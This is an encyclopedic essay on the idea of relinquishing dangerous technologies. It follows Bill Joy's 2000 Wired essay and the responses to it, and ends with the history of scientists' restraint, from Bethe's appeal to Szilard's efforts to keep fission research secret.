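# Relinquishing dangerous technologies by voluntary restraint, selective bans or legal prohibition

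## Bill Joy's proposal and the technologies it was about

Relinquishment means deciding not to develop, study or use a feasible technology because it seems too dangerous. The word is used in debates about technology largely because of *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay the American computer scientist Bill Joy published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might cause human extinction, and that the only realistic protection was not to develop the parts of these fields that were too dangerous. Others have since applied the word to scientists' refusal to do certain work, agreed limits on particular designs, and legal bans on entire fields of research, including some kinds of artificial intelligence.

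Joy was himself a builder of technology. As a graduate student he had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its chief scientist when the essay appeared. *Manifest Technology* (2000), a newspaper profile by Dixon, noted that *Fortune* magazine had called him "The Edison of the Internet".

Joy traced his alarm to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference session in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle that progress would accelerate until humans became robots or fused with them. Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear an inventor with Kurzweil's record treat them as a near prospect. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The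 Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage in it predicted that either people would drift into such dependence on intelligent machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide", or a small elite would control the machines and have no further use for everyone else. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning.

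The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Joy read next, expected robots to outcompete humans for matter and energy and eventually to succeed them. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was still uneasy when, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules was now practical. Joy had expected the steady improvement of computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010, but he now thought it could continue to 2030. That October he gave a short version of his argument to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000).

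### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy abbreviated his three technologies to GNR, in deliberate contrast to NBC, the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

Joy accepted that genetic engineering might cure most diseases and improve crops, but he specifically feared that it would also let someone create a "White Plague". He took the name from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by grief, releases a disease that kills selectively. He included artificial intelligence in robotics, and thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species able to make evolved copies of itself.

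The word "nanotechnology" has changed its meaning. Most of what companies now sell under the name is materials science, such as scratch-resistant coatings and waterproof fabrics. Joy meant molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products with programmable molecular machines. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter from a book that Drexler co-wrote and Joy cited, compares it to an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot arms, "but a million times smaller and working a million times faster". Popular accounts say such machines would build things atom by atom. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the field, Drexler considers that phrase technically inaccurate; his designs would position reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. The early literature called a general-purpose machine of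 this kind an assembler.

An assembler that could build another assembler would be a replicator, meaning any organism or machine that can copy itself, as bacteria do. Replicators are alarming because they can multiply so quickly. If a machine copied itself once an hour, and every copy did the same, one machine would become nearly 17 million within a day. In 1986 Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People in the field named this the gray goo problem. Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, prefers the term "global ecophagy" and defines it as the global conversion of the natural environment into replicas of the machines.

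Drexler later withdrew much of the alarm. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) he explained that he had described a worst case because he feared the public would be too taken with the benefits to think about the risks, and he now called the scenario an "obsolete distraction". He had come to think that the efficient way to make things with molecular machines is a desktop factory whose tiny parts are bolted in place, and that a part removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. In a paper whose abstract appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that such a factory need not be able to move about, feed on natural resources or mutate. They did not claim that gray goo was physically impossible, and they wanted to prohibit building anything like it. But they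 thought non-replicating weapons were the greater danger, because they were easier to make and more likely to attract money.

This weakens Joy's case more for accidents than for weapons. He had written that gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", which becomes much less likely if manufacturers have no reason to build a free-living replicator. Someone might still want to build one as a weapon, and Drexler and Phoenix could say only that the work would be very hard.

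### What became of the forecasts

Joy put dates on several of his expectations, and by late 2026 the ones about nanotechnology had failed. He expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative" by about 2010, yet Nanowerk (2026) still describes integration, or combining molecular devices into working arrays, as the field's steepest challenge. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" by 2020, but nobody has built one. The nearest thing is a set of experiments at a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, brought a silicon surface down onto a specially made molecule, at four degrees above absolute zero, so that the molecule left two carbon atoms at a chosen spot. They repeated this to draw an X of 18 atoms. Single placements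 worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. This is impressive chemistry but far from manufacturing, because at that rate, without error correction, a hundred placements in a row would succeed only about once in a thousand tries. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence. Joy's other dates have not yet passed. He expected computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 by 2030, a doubling every eighteen months, and thought intelligent robots possible by the same year. Machine intelligence has come closest to his schedule. Even Pethokoukis, in a hostile retrospective, *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, granted that AI had become powerful enough to deserve the debate, and it has advanced a good deal since. Joy gave no date for an engineered plague, and Pethokoukis judges the uses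 of gene editing so far "more promising than scary".

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Pethokoukis raises the possibility that fears like Joy's kept the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American funding programme begun in 2000, away from Drexler's kind of research. Drexler, who had more direct knowledge, complained in 2004 that the gray goo scare had hindered research. If they are right, the absence of an assembler is weaker evidence against Joy's technical judgement than it seems, though the primitive state of the 2026 experiments suggests that building one was also hard.

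### The argument for giving something up

Joy's argument starts with technologies that can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator multiplies the harm it does, so the damage from a single accident or attack may have no natural limit. He knew a mild form of the problem from computer networks, where self-copying messages can take down a service, but engineered organisms or machines would do physical damage.

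Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities. Joy thought GNR weapons would need neither big facilities nor scarce ingredients: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and it would give individuals and small groups a power that only states had held. Nobody could contain the knowledge once it was available, since people can copy ideas freely without mining or refining anything.

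Joy offers little evidence for this, and the three technologies probably differ. The carbon-placing experiments of 2026 needed an ultra-high vacuum, extreme cold and custom-made molecules, which a lone malcontent would be unlikely to have. Joy's claim would have to apply to a later stage, when somebody had already built an assembler and a second user needed only a design file.

Governments developed the twentieth century's weapons, mostly in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for profit. Joy remarked that there is no profit in publicising the dangers. Specialists call a technology dual use when its beneficial and destructive applications are hard to separate. Joy did not use the term, but he described the same condition when he wrote that the GNR technologies "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". Research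 on how a virus infects cells, for example, is useful both to vaccine makers and to people who want to cause harm. The danger therefore accumulates through advances that are each sensible on their own, without anyone having chosen it.

Joy's evidence that such a process is hard to stop was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some suggested stopping, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director, argued for carrying on. Joy thought the work continued mainly because of momentum. An early calculation had raised the possibility that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation lowered the estimated risk to three in a million, and the scientists went ahead. Joy wrote that in 2000 there was no comparable enemy, only "our habits, our desires,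 our economic system, and our competitive need to know".

Joy cited two estimates of the likelihood of disaster. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both are judgements rather than measurements. Joy left out that Leslie's estimate covered five centuries. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Leslie's book, the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell quoted him as feeling "inclined to say" that the chance of surviving that long was perhaps as high as 70 percent. Bracewell objected that Leslie had catalogued the separate risks at length and then declined to combine them by the standard actuarial method.

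Leslie's own account shows how soft his estimate was. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, began with a risk of about 5 percent, which he called a "guesstimate", and raised it to 40 percent because of the cosmologist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which is probabilistic. About one in ten of all humans ever born is alive now, so people alive today are fairly typical if humanity dies out soon. If humanity lasts for many more centuries, they are very unusual, perhaps one in 10,000 of the eventual total. On this argument, we should hesitate to believe we are so unusual, and so should give more weight to an early end. Taken at face value, those numbers favour early extinction by a factor of a thousand, which by Bayes's rule would raise a 5 percent risk to about 98 percent. Leslie's 40 percent corresponds to a factor of only about 13, so he was plainly discounting the argument by feel. He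 also thought gray goo was probably another two or three centuries away, much later than Joy expected.

None of this refutes Joy's argument, because a 5 percent chance of extinction would be reason enough to look for a remedy. He considered three remedies.

Some people proposed leaving Earth and spreading through the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Joy asked who would be responsible for the billions left behind, and doubted that the emigrants would escape their problems, which might travel with them or follow later. Others proposed defences, such as Drexler's active shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also argued that shields against the dangers of genetics and robotics could not be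 ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He based this sweeping claim on only the immune system analogy and the troubled history of missile defence.

Having ruled out escape and shields, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The limit on knowledge follows from his second step, because if knowledge alone is enough to make these technologies, a ban on building them comes too late. He admitted that this limit conflicts with a respect for open inquiry that dates back to Aristotle, but argued that a clear danger of extinction justified re-examining even that. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as an encouraging example.

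Joy did not list the research he wanted people to give up. Dixon, writing six months after the essay, described the proposal as "voluntary relinquishment" and found little practical detail in it. Yet Joy had called for an ethical code for scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and had also written of "enforcing relinquishment" through inspection on an unprecedented scale. A reader could take him to be asking for voluntary restraint, legal restrictions, or both.

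## What relinquishment can mean

Most proposals for relinquishment differ in who gives something up, what exactly they give up, what holds them to it (such as a voluntary commitment or a law), and how long it lasts. Joy and his critics often differed on these points without saying so, and then argued about relinquishment in general when their disagreement was more specific.

A single researcher, a profession, a company, a state or all states may give something up, and everyone outside the group stays free to carry on. They may give up the use or possession of a technology, a particular design, a type of experiment, a whole field or the pursuit of some kind of knowledge. Conscience, a professional norm, a funding agency's rules, a statute or a treaty may bind them. These constraints differ in whom they bind and how tightly. A funding rule stops work that depends on that agency's money but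 has no effect on a company that pays for its own research. A treaty binds governments, which then usually need statutes to bind their citizens.

Arguments about relinquishment can easily overlook how long it would last. James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, mentions that the watchdog group ETC called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were investigated and the social effects mitigated. This moratorium is formally temporary, but it might last forever in practice because it would be hard to certify that every safety issue had been investigated.

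### One machine under different rules

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, proposed a guideline under which nanotechnologists would give up developing machines that can copy themselves in the open environment, living off whatever they find there. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, describes these machines as "physical entities that can self-replicate in a natural environment". Nanotechnologists who followed the guideline would be giving up a design, and giving up something else instead would affect the same machines quite differently.

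| What people give up | What they may no longer do | What they may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Release the machine outdoors | Build it and keep it in a sealed laboratory |
| Possession | Keep a working machine anywhere | Design one on paper or simulate it |
| The design | Develop any machine able to copy itself outdoors | Build molecular factories, or replicators that need an ingredient rare in nature |
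| Experiments | Test self-copying in hardware, even in a sealed room | Simulate replication and build machines that cannot copy themselves |
| Knowledge | Investigate how such a machine could feed and copy itself | Do nanotechnology research with no bearing on replication |
| The whole field | Do any molecular nanotechnology, including work on harmless factories | Work in other fields, including on living replicators |

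The rows cannot be ranked neatly from mild to severe. A ban on molecular nanotechnology would not stop a biologist from engineering a bacterium that spreads outdoors, but a limit on knowledge about replication might. That limit would probably also stop some defensive research, since anyone who wants to detect or destroy a replicator has to study how it works.

Even when relinquishment applies only to certain designs, its effect depends heavily on how the rule is worded. Kurzweil's second example is a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Under what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the Broadcast Architecture, each machine would instead have to fetch those instructions from a secure central server. This rule would prohibit a machine that carried its own instructions but could survive only in a factory tank, which Foresight's guideline would allow.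 It would allow a machine that lived outdoors on broadcast instructions, which the guideline would prohibit.

How much protection any row of the table provides depends on the answers to the other three questions. If one nanotechnologist refuses to build the machine on grounds of conscience, a colleague may still build it. Foresight's guideline would apply to the people who accept it as a professional norm. A statute would apply to everyone in a country, and a treaty could extend the same rule to every country that signed, although the lone malcontent Joy feared would presumably ignore both. Any of these commitments could be permanent, or could end once someone showed that the machines could be contained.

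### Regulation, delay and secrecy

Safety regulation sets conditions for doing something, while relinquishment means not doing it. A single rule can combine the two. For example, a rule that allows people to build replicators only in sealed laboratories regulates building them and prohibits releasing them.

Insurance blurs the border further. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang, 2006), Joy said he would like to build the price of catastrophe into the cost of doing business. Insurers would charge more for dangerous things, and "the most expensive would be withdrawn" without any official banning them. A footnote to Joy's original essay cites the extreme case, David Forrest's argument about strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm regardless of fault. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so in theory nobody should develop nanotechnology under strict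 liability, even though the rule doesn't prohibit it.

People who delay a technology, unlike those who relinquish it, still intend to go ahead. A moratorium lies between the two, and its supporters may disagree about whether they are delaying or relinquishing. Some may expect to meet the condition for lifting it within a few years, while others may support it because they expect that nobody ever will.

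Researchers who withhold a publication practise a kind of selective relinquishment. They give up publishing but not the technology, since they keep the knowledge and can go on using it. For everyone else, the effect is much the same as if nobody had done the research, until someone leaks or repeats it. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy raised the possibility of a version of this in which a company studying a dangerous virus in search of a cure might receive an unpublished patent, which would protect its commercial rights without revealing what it had learned. He doubted the idea almost immediately. He could not see how anyone would enforce a secret patent, and it reminded him of Kafka.

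### What Joy's essay supports

In his October 1999 address to the American Academy, Joy said that science was providing "possibilities but no useful limits" and asked for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become. He did not use the word relinquishment. His April 2000 essay went further, but its central sentence is ambiguous. To "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" could mean limiting all three GNR fields or only the dangerous parts of them, and limiting a technology does not always mean stopping it.

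His examples differ too much to settle what relinquishment means. In one, the United States abandoned biological weapons without waiting for any other state. He wrote that the conventions on biological and chemical weapons of 1972 and 1993 embodied the same relinquishment, by many states under treaty. He also used the word for the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, which Oppenheimer worked on and which proposed that nations hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. States would then have given up control of the work without humanity giving up the work itself. He also thought that cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100 would remove the threat of extinction, so giving up most of a technology might be enough.

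In other passages, Joy considers relinquishment by individuals. He endorsed the physicist Hans Bethe's appeal to all scientists to "cease and desist" from work on weapons of mass destruction. He also wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on making software reliable if he came to think it made the world less safe. Joy told Salon that he did not expect this, because defenders need reliability, whereas attackers need overwhelming force. Others doubted that his own work was blameless. *Guiding Science* (Scheinin, 2001) reports that at a public forum in San Francisco in February 2001, the roboticist Manuela Veloso told him she would close her laboratory if he shut Sun. She said that advances in robotics depended on fast computers, which he had made.

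Joy's essay fits selective relinquishment better than abandoning whole fields. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was "probably a good thing, if developed with proper care", which is hard to reconcile with giving up genetic engineering. He wrote of verifying the relinquishment of "certain GNR technologies", and said the difficulty would depend on how well inspectors could tell relinquished work from "legitimate activities". A field that had been closed entirely would have no legitimate activities. He also expected companies to keep pursuing the GNR technologies widely, and designed his idea of inspection around that.

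Some of Joy's statements can still be read as supporting the broader interpretation. He concluded that "certain knowledge is too dangerous and is best forgone" without saying which knowledge. In 2000, Walker asked him in *An Interview with Bill Joy* whether he saw a political movement capable of constraining "the entire sector of technological development". Joy replied, "That would be very rational." He then called for new institutions and "extreme caution", but did not mention a ban.

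The essay is clearer about what should bind people. Joy presented the scientists' oath as part of verification, which would also require scientists to have the courage to report colleagues who broke the rules, "even at high personal cost". The oath would therefore support enforcement more than replace it. It is unclear how much such an oath could achieve. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* quotes one that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed. It opens with a vow to practise one's profession "with conscience and dignity". Two scientists could sincerely take that vow and still disagree about whether to build a replicator.

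### How his readers took him

In one of the earliest and mildest reports, Markoff (2000) wrote that Joy had challenged scientists and engineers to rethink their ethics and "step back from advances that might ultimately threaten the human species". Joy also told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in these technologies in the commercial world.

Critics mostly took relinquishment to mean something much stronger. In *Joy to the World*, published in Reason, the journalist Virginia Postrel summed up Bill Joy's message as "Technological research must be stopped" and argued that people would have powerful incentives to ignore "a total ban". In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos framed the question as whether to stop computer science research to prevent machines that might surpass humanity, and answered "Absolutely not."

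Max More, a transhumanist philosopher (transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology), gave the widest interpretation. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he described Joy's policy as the worldwide relinquishment of genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology and robotics "and all associated fields". Quoting only part of a sentence, More claimed Joy assumed that "we could agree, as a species" to hold back from these technologies. Joy had written that if humanity could agree on what it wanted and where it was headed, "we might understand what we can and should relinquish", which left open what to give up.

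Hughes, writing seven years after the essay, put Joy and ETC among the "advocates of technology bans". In the next sentence he objected to "technology moratoria", and elsewhere he called Joy's proposal "global relinquishment". He used these terms more or less interchangeably, although a moratorium is meant to end, and neither a moratorium nor relinquishment has to be imposed by law. The differences hardly mattered to his argument, since he thought none of these measures would happen and wanted international regulation instead. But his wording made ETC's conditional halt to all nanotechnology look like the same policy as Joy's limits on "certain" technologies.

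### Kurzweil's scale

Kurzweil was more careful than most of the critics. He too described Joy's recommendation as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research", but he agreed that some relinquishment was a responsible answer to real dangers. He distinguished three levels at which it could apply. The broadest, which Kaczynski wanted, renounces all technology. The next gives up particular fields, such as nanotechnology. The narrowest, which Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, gives up particular designs, as Foresight's guideline does. Kurzweil accepted only the narrowest because he thought the broader levels were neither feasible nor desirable. He reported that he and Joy both thought technology should progress, and that any disagreement between them was about "granularity".

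The scale improved on arguing for or against relinquishment as such, but it measures only what people give up, not who is involved, what binds them or for how long. A permanent treaty against one design, enforced by inspectors entering private laboratories, might restrict people more than a voluntary two-year halt to research in an entire field. Kurzweil's own programme was not especially permissive about enforcement, since he wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance alongside professional ethics.

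Kurzweil's defense of fine-grained relinquishment also contains a tension. He quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good, and agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. If they were completely entangled, fine-grained relinquishment would fail too. Kurzweil presumably thought that people could separate one design from another more easily than one field from another. This is plausible for free-living replicators but much less obvious for research on viruses.

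Kurzweil also seems to have thought that Joy's fears implied more than Joy was asking for. According to a newspaper account excerpted by the Foresight Institute, Joy called for some limits on the information that individuals can access during a debate with Kurzweil at Carnegie Mellon University. Kurzweil replied that to prevent the apocalypse Joy feared, "you'd basically have to stop all technological development". His claim is about what prevention would require, so it could be true even if Joy had never proposed anything so broad.

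### What Joy later said he meant

Joy (2000) gave his fullest answer within months, in *Gare aux robots cinglés* ("Beware of crazy robots"), an August article in the French newspaper *Libération* that set out a graded list of measures. He wrote that scientists and engineers should write their own Hippocratic oath, and that the public should debate the new technologies. Companies that wanted to use dangerous techniques should have to buy expensive insurance, which would push them towards safer ones. Extremely dangerous experiments, such as work on the smallpox genome, should take place only in secure laboratories under international control, even when the research was commercial. Society should simply ban a few things, such as "unlimited" nanotechnology. He added that some leading nanotechnologists agreed.

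He did not define "unlimited". If he meant machines that can keep copying themselves without outside control, his ban would apply to nearly the same machines as Foresight's guideline, but it would be legally binding. Either way, his list allows work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to continue and prohibits only the most extreme cases, so it is hard to believe that he wanted to stop all three fields.

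That autumn he seemed to retreat even from this. According to a *Wired* report relayed by the Foresight Institute, he said in a conference talk that people had misinterpreted him as wanting a ban on some types of research, when he was simply calling for a return to common sense. But he had called for a ban on unlimited nanotechnology about two months earlier. Perhaps he was objecting to the emphasis, or the reporter compressed what he said.

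At the San Francisco forum in February 2001, Joy came closer to broad relinquishment than he had in the essay. According to Scheinin, he suggested that perhaps science should stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. This is Scheinin's paraphrase, but it is consistent with Joy's quoted remark that he could "imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group". His position therefore did not narrow steadily after the essay.

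Joy's statements are also inconsistent about the role of government. Castillo, in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, reported a talk at Harvard in May 2000 in which Joy said that once computer code could be a weapon, the law might have to distinguish speech from weapons more precisely, perhaps through a constitutional amendment. He did not propose a governing body. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, he told Reiss (2003) that he stood by everything he had written, but added, "I'm not saying the government should do it." He said scientific communities had to police themselves. Yet in the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004), he wanted to force businesses to insure against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and it is hard to see who but a government could force them. The two statements are compatible if he wanted the state to make companies pay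 for risk and scientists to decide what was risky. His example of a bad centralised strategy in 2003 was a government surveillance programme, which makes this reading a little more likely.

Joy repeatedly argued for restricting access to dangerous technology and information. A few weeks after the essay appeared, he told Salon that he was not worried about commercial companies. Managing many companies with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult but "not inconceivable", whereas he could not accept every person in the world having it. He said individuals could not be free to use anything so powerful, so their actions, the information or the tools would have to be restricted. By 2004 he wanted guilds of scientists to have the authority to restrict dangerous ideas. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT* quotes him as saying, "Perhaps there would be secrets." In 2005 he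 and Kurzweil jointly opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and Kurzweil wrote that year that both of them rejected giving up major fields. In 2006 Joy told Huang that handling some information differently would greatly reduce the risk "without losing much of our ability to innovate".

Most of this is secrecy, which a society could adopt without relinquishing any technology. His view of defence had also changed. The essay had dismissed defensive shields, but by 2006 his venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including antiviral drugs and faster vaccines.

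Joy is partly to blame for the confusion. He told Reiss that the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions. He did publish a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post* soon after the essay, and wished that more people had noticed it. He also wrote a book of prescriptions but held it back because they did not satisfy him.

### Disputes about words and disputes about substance

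Much of the disagreement over what to relinquish was about wording. By August 2000 Joy wanted to prohibit unlimited nanotechnology and allow the rest of the field. Kurzweil endorsed Foresight's guideline against free-living replicators, and even Max More accepted voluntarily giving up inherently dangerous methods where safer ones existed. Hughes objected that a complete ban on work with pathogens such as smallpox would delay vaccines, but Joy's list would have confined smallpox research to secure laboratories under international control. Hughes himself wanted something close to this, with international agencies that had the power to verify and enforce rules.

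Joy and More would still have disagreed on other points even if they had defined relinquishment precisely. Joy wanted some limits to be compulsory, while More thought that reckless or hostile developers would refuse even narrow limits, so restraint could only be piecemeal. He also held that the free search for knowledge might be worth more than better odds of survival, which would be a reason to reject even a narrow version of Joy's proposal.

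In a passage that the Foresight Institute excerpted, Dertouzos objected that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance, yet Joy wanted them to decide in advance which technologies to give up. Dertouzos preferred to wait for evidence that the dangers were more than imaginary. His objection applies to giving up a single design as well as a whole field, but it is weaker when the danger is easy to foresee, as with a machine built to multiply outdoors. Waiting is also a poor policy if the first clear evidence would be an irreversible accident, which was Joy's worry about self-replication.

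The sharpest disagreement was over how much benefit to sacrifice. In October 2000 Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer and other devastating conditions that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. He thought the question should be rhetorical. Four months later, in San Francisco, Joy in effect answered that if the harm to society was dire enough, "we don't have to fix it". Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, objected that everyone's health was at stake, not only that of individual patients. Scheinin reported that Joy replied that not knowing everything "may have group benefit as well".

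## Voluntary restraint by scientists and companies

The main argument for letting scientific communities police themselves, as Joy wanted in 2003, is speed. Specialists are usually the first to see a danger, because they are doing the experiments, and they can stop within weeks. A legislature has to hear about the danger, understand it and agree on wording precise enough to enforce, and by then the work may be finished.

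Voluntary restraint also avoids giving anyone the power to search laboratories or jail researchers, a power that might outlast the danger that justified it. If the danger turns out to be small, scientists can resume their work without having to persuade anyone to repeal a law. But voluntary restraint helps only if nearly everyone able to do the work stops.

### Bethe's appeal and Joy's oath

The simplest kind of restraint is for an individual scientist to refuse to work on a dangerous technology. In 1995, Hans Bethe, who had directed the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project, called on scientists in all countries to stop work on further nuclear weapons, and on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that nobody could be certain whether or when nations would agree to stop developing nuclear weapons, but that "individual scientists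 can still influence this process by withholding their skills". In the Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, he said that countries such as Iraq and North Korea made complete nuclear disarmament impossible, but that 50 weapons would be enough.

Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, released the appeal in Hiroshima on 25 July 1995, at a conference of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with arms control. The federation's *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) lists several other veterans of the bomb project among those who endorsed the appeal, including Glenn Seaborg and Victor Weisskopf. All but one of the Pugwash council members present also signed, although Pugwash had never issued such an appeal. Some observers said that scientists find it much easier to make demands of governments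 than of colleagues, because an appeal to colleagues implies criticism of anyone who continues the work.

It is hard to show that anybody stopped work because of the appeal. Two years later Bethe asked for something stronger. In a letter excerpted by the Acronym Institute, he wrote that he would not fund experiments, computer simulations "or even creative thought" aimed at new categories of nuclear weapons. A government can stop a weapons laboratory by withdrawing its funding, whether or not the scientists agree. One scientist's refusal may achieve little. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when it became clear that Germany would not get the bomb, and the others finished the American bomb without him.

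Joy thought that a scientists' oath, together with a duty to blow the whistle, would answer Bethe's call. The duty, which Bethe's letter lacked, helps because colleagues can notice forbidden work that outsiders would not see. But a whistleblower needs someone to report to, and under a purely voluntary arrangement the worst penalty is disgrace, which would probably restrain only scientists who care about their reputations.

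### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise restraint across nuclear physics. In 1933 he had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and frees further neutrons that break up more atoms. He patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists suspected him of wanting the patent for money and thought the reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

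In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium atoms could split, or fission. He proposed secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

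On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the only other one doing the crucial experiment. He warned that fission might lead to bombs, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. The French had good reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited.

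By mid-March the Columbia group had found that fission releases neutrons. German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. Joliot's group then announced in *Nature* that fission released neutrons, and Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to withhold results too, because otherwise the Americans would know his results without sharing their own.

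On 31 March Szilard's friend Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the scheme. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that a fission bomb would work or that anyone could keep the secret.

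Around 5 April, Joliot and his colleagues cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's findings. Szilard explained that those findings concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but on 7 April the French replied that they would publish. Weart found several reasons for their refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his group might lose funding to develop nuclear power if it lost priority. The French doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written. They also doubted that papers passing privately among four countries could be kept from Germany.

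*Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research. Columbia released its papers too.

The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, counts Fermi among the foreign-born physicists behind the plan and attributes its failure to Joliot's refusal. This is a little unfair to Joliot, because Fermi went along only reluctantly and his silence in February gave the French one reason to distrust the plan.

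Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found by measurement that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, the administrator who oversaw the Columbia group, asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted the plutonium route to a bomb, which turned out to be the easiest.

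In June 1940 a paper from Berkeley revealed the first step of that route, because its authors had not seen the connection with fission. Other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send fission papers to a committee before printing them. He promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks his committee controlled publication of all American fission research, with no government participation.

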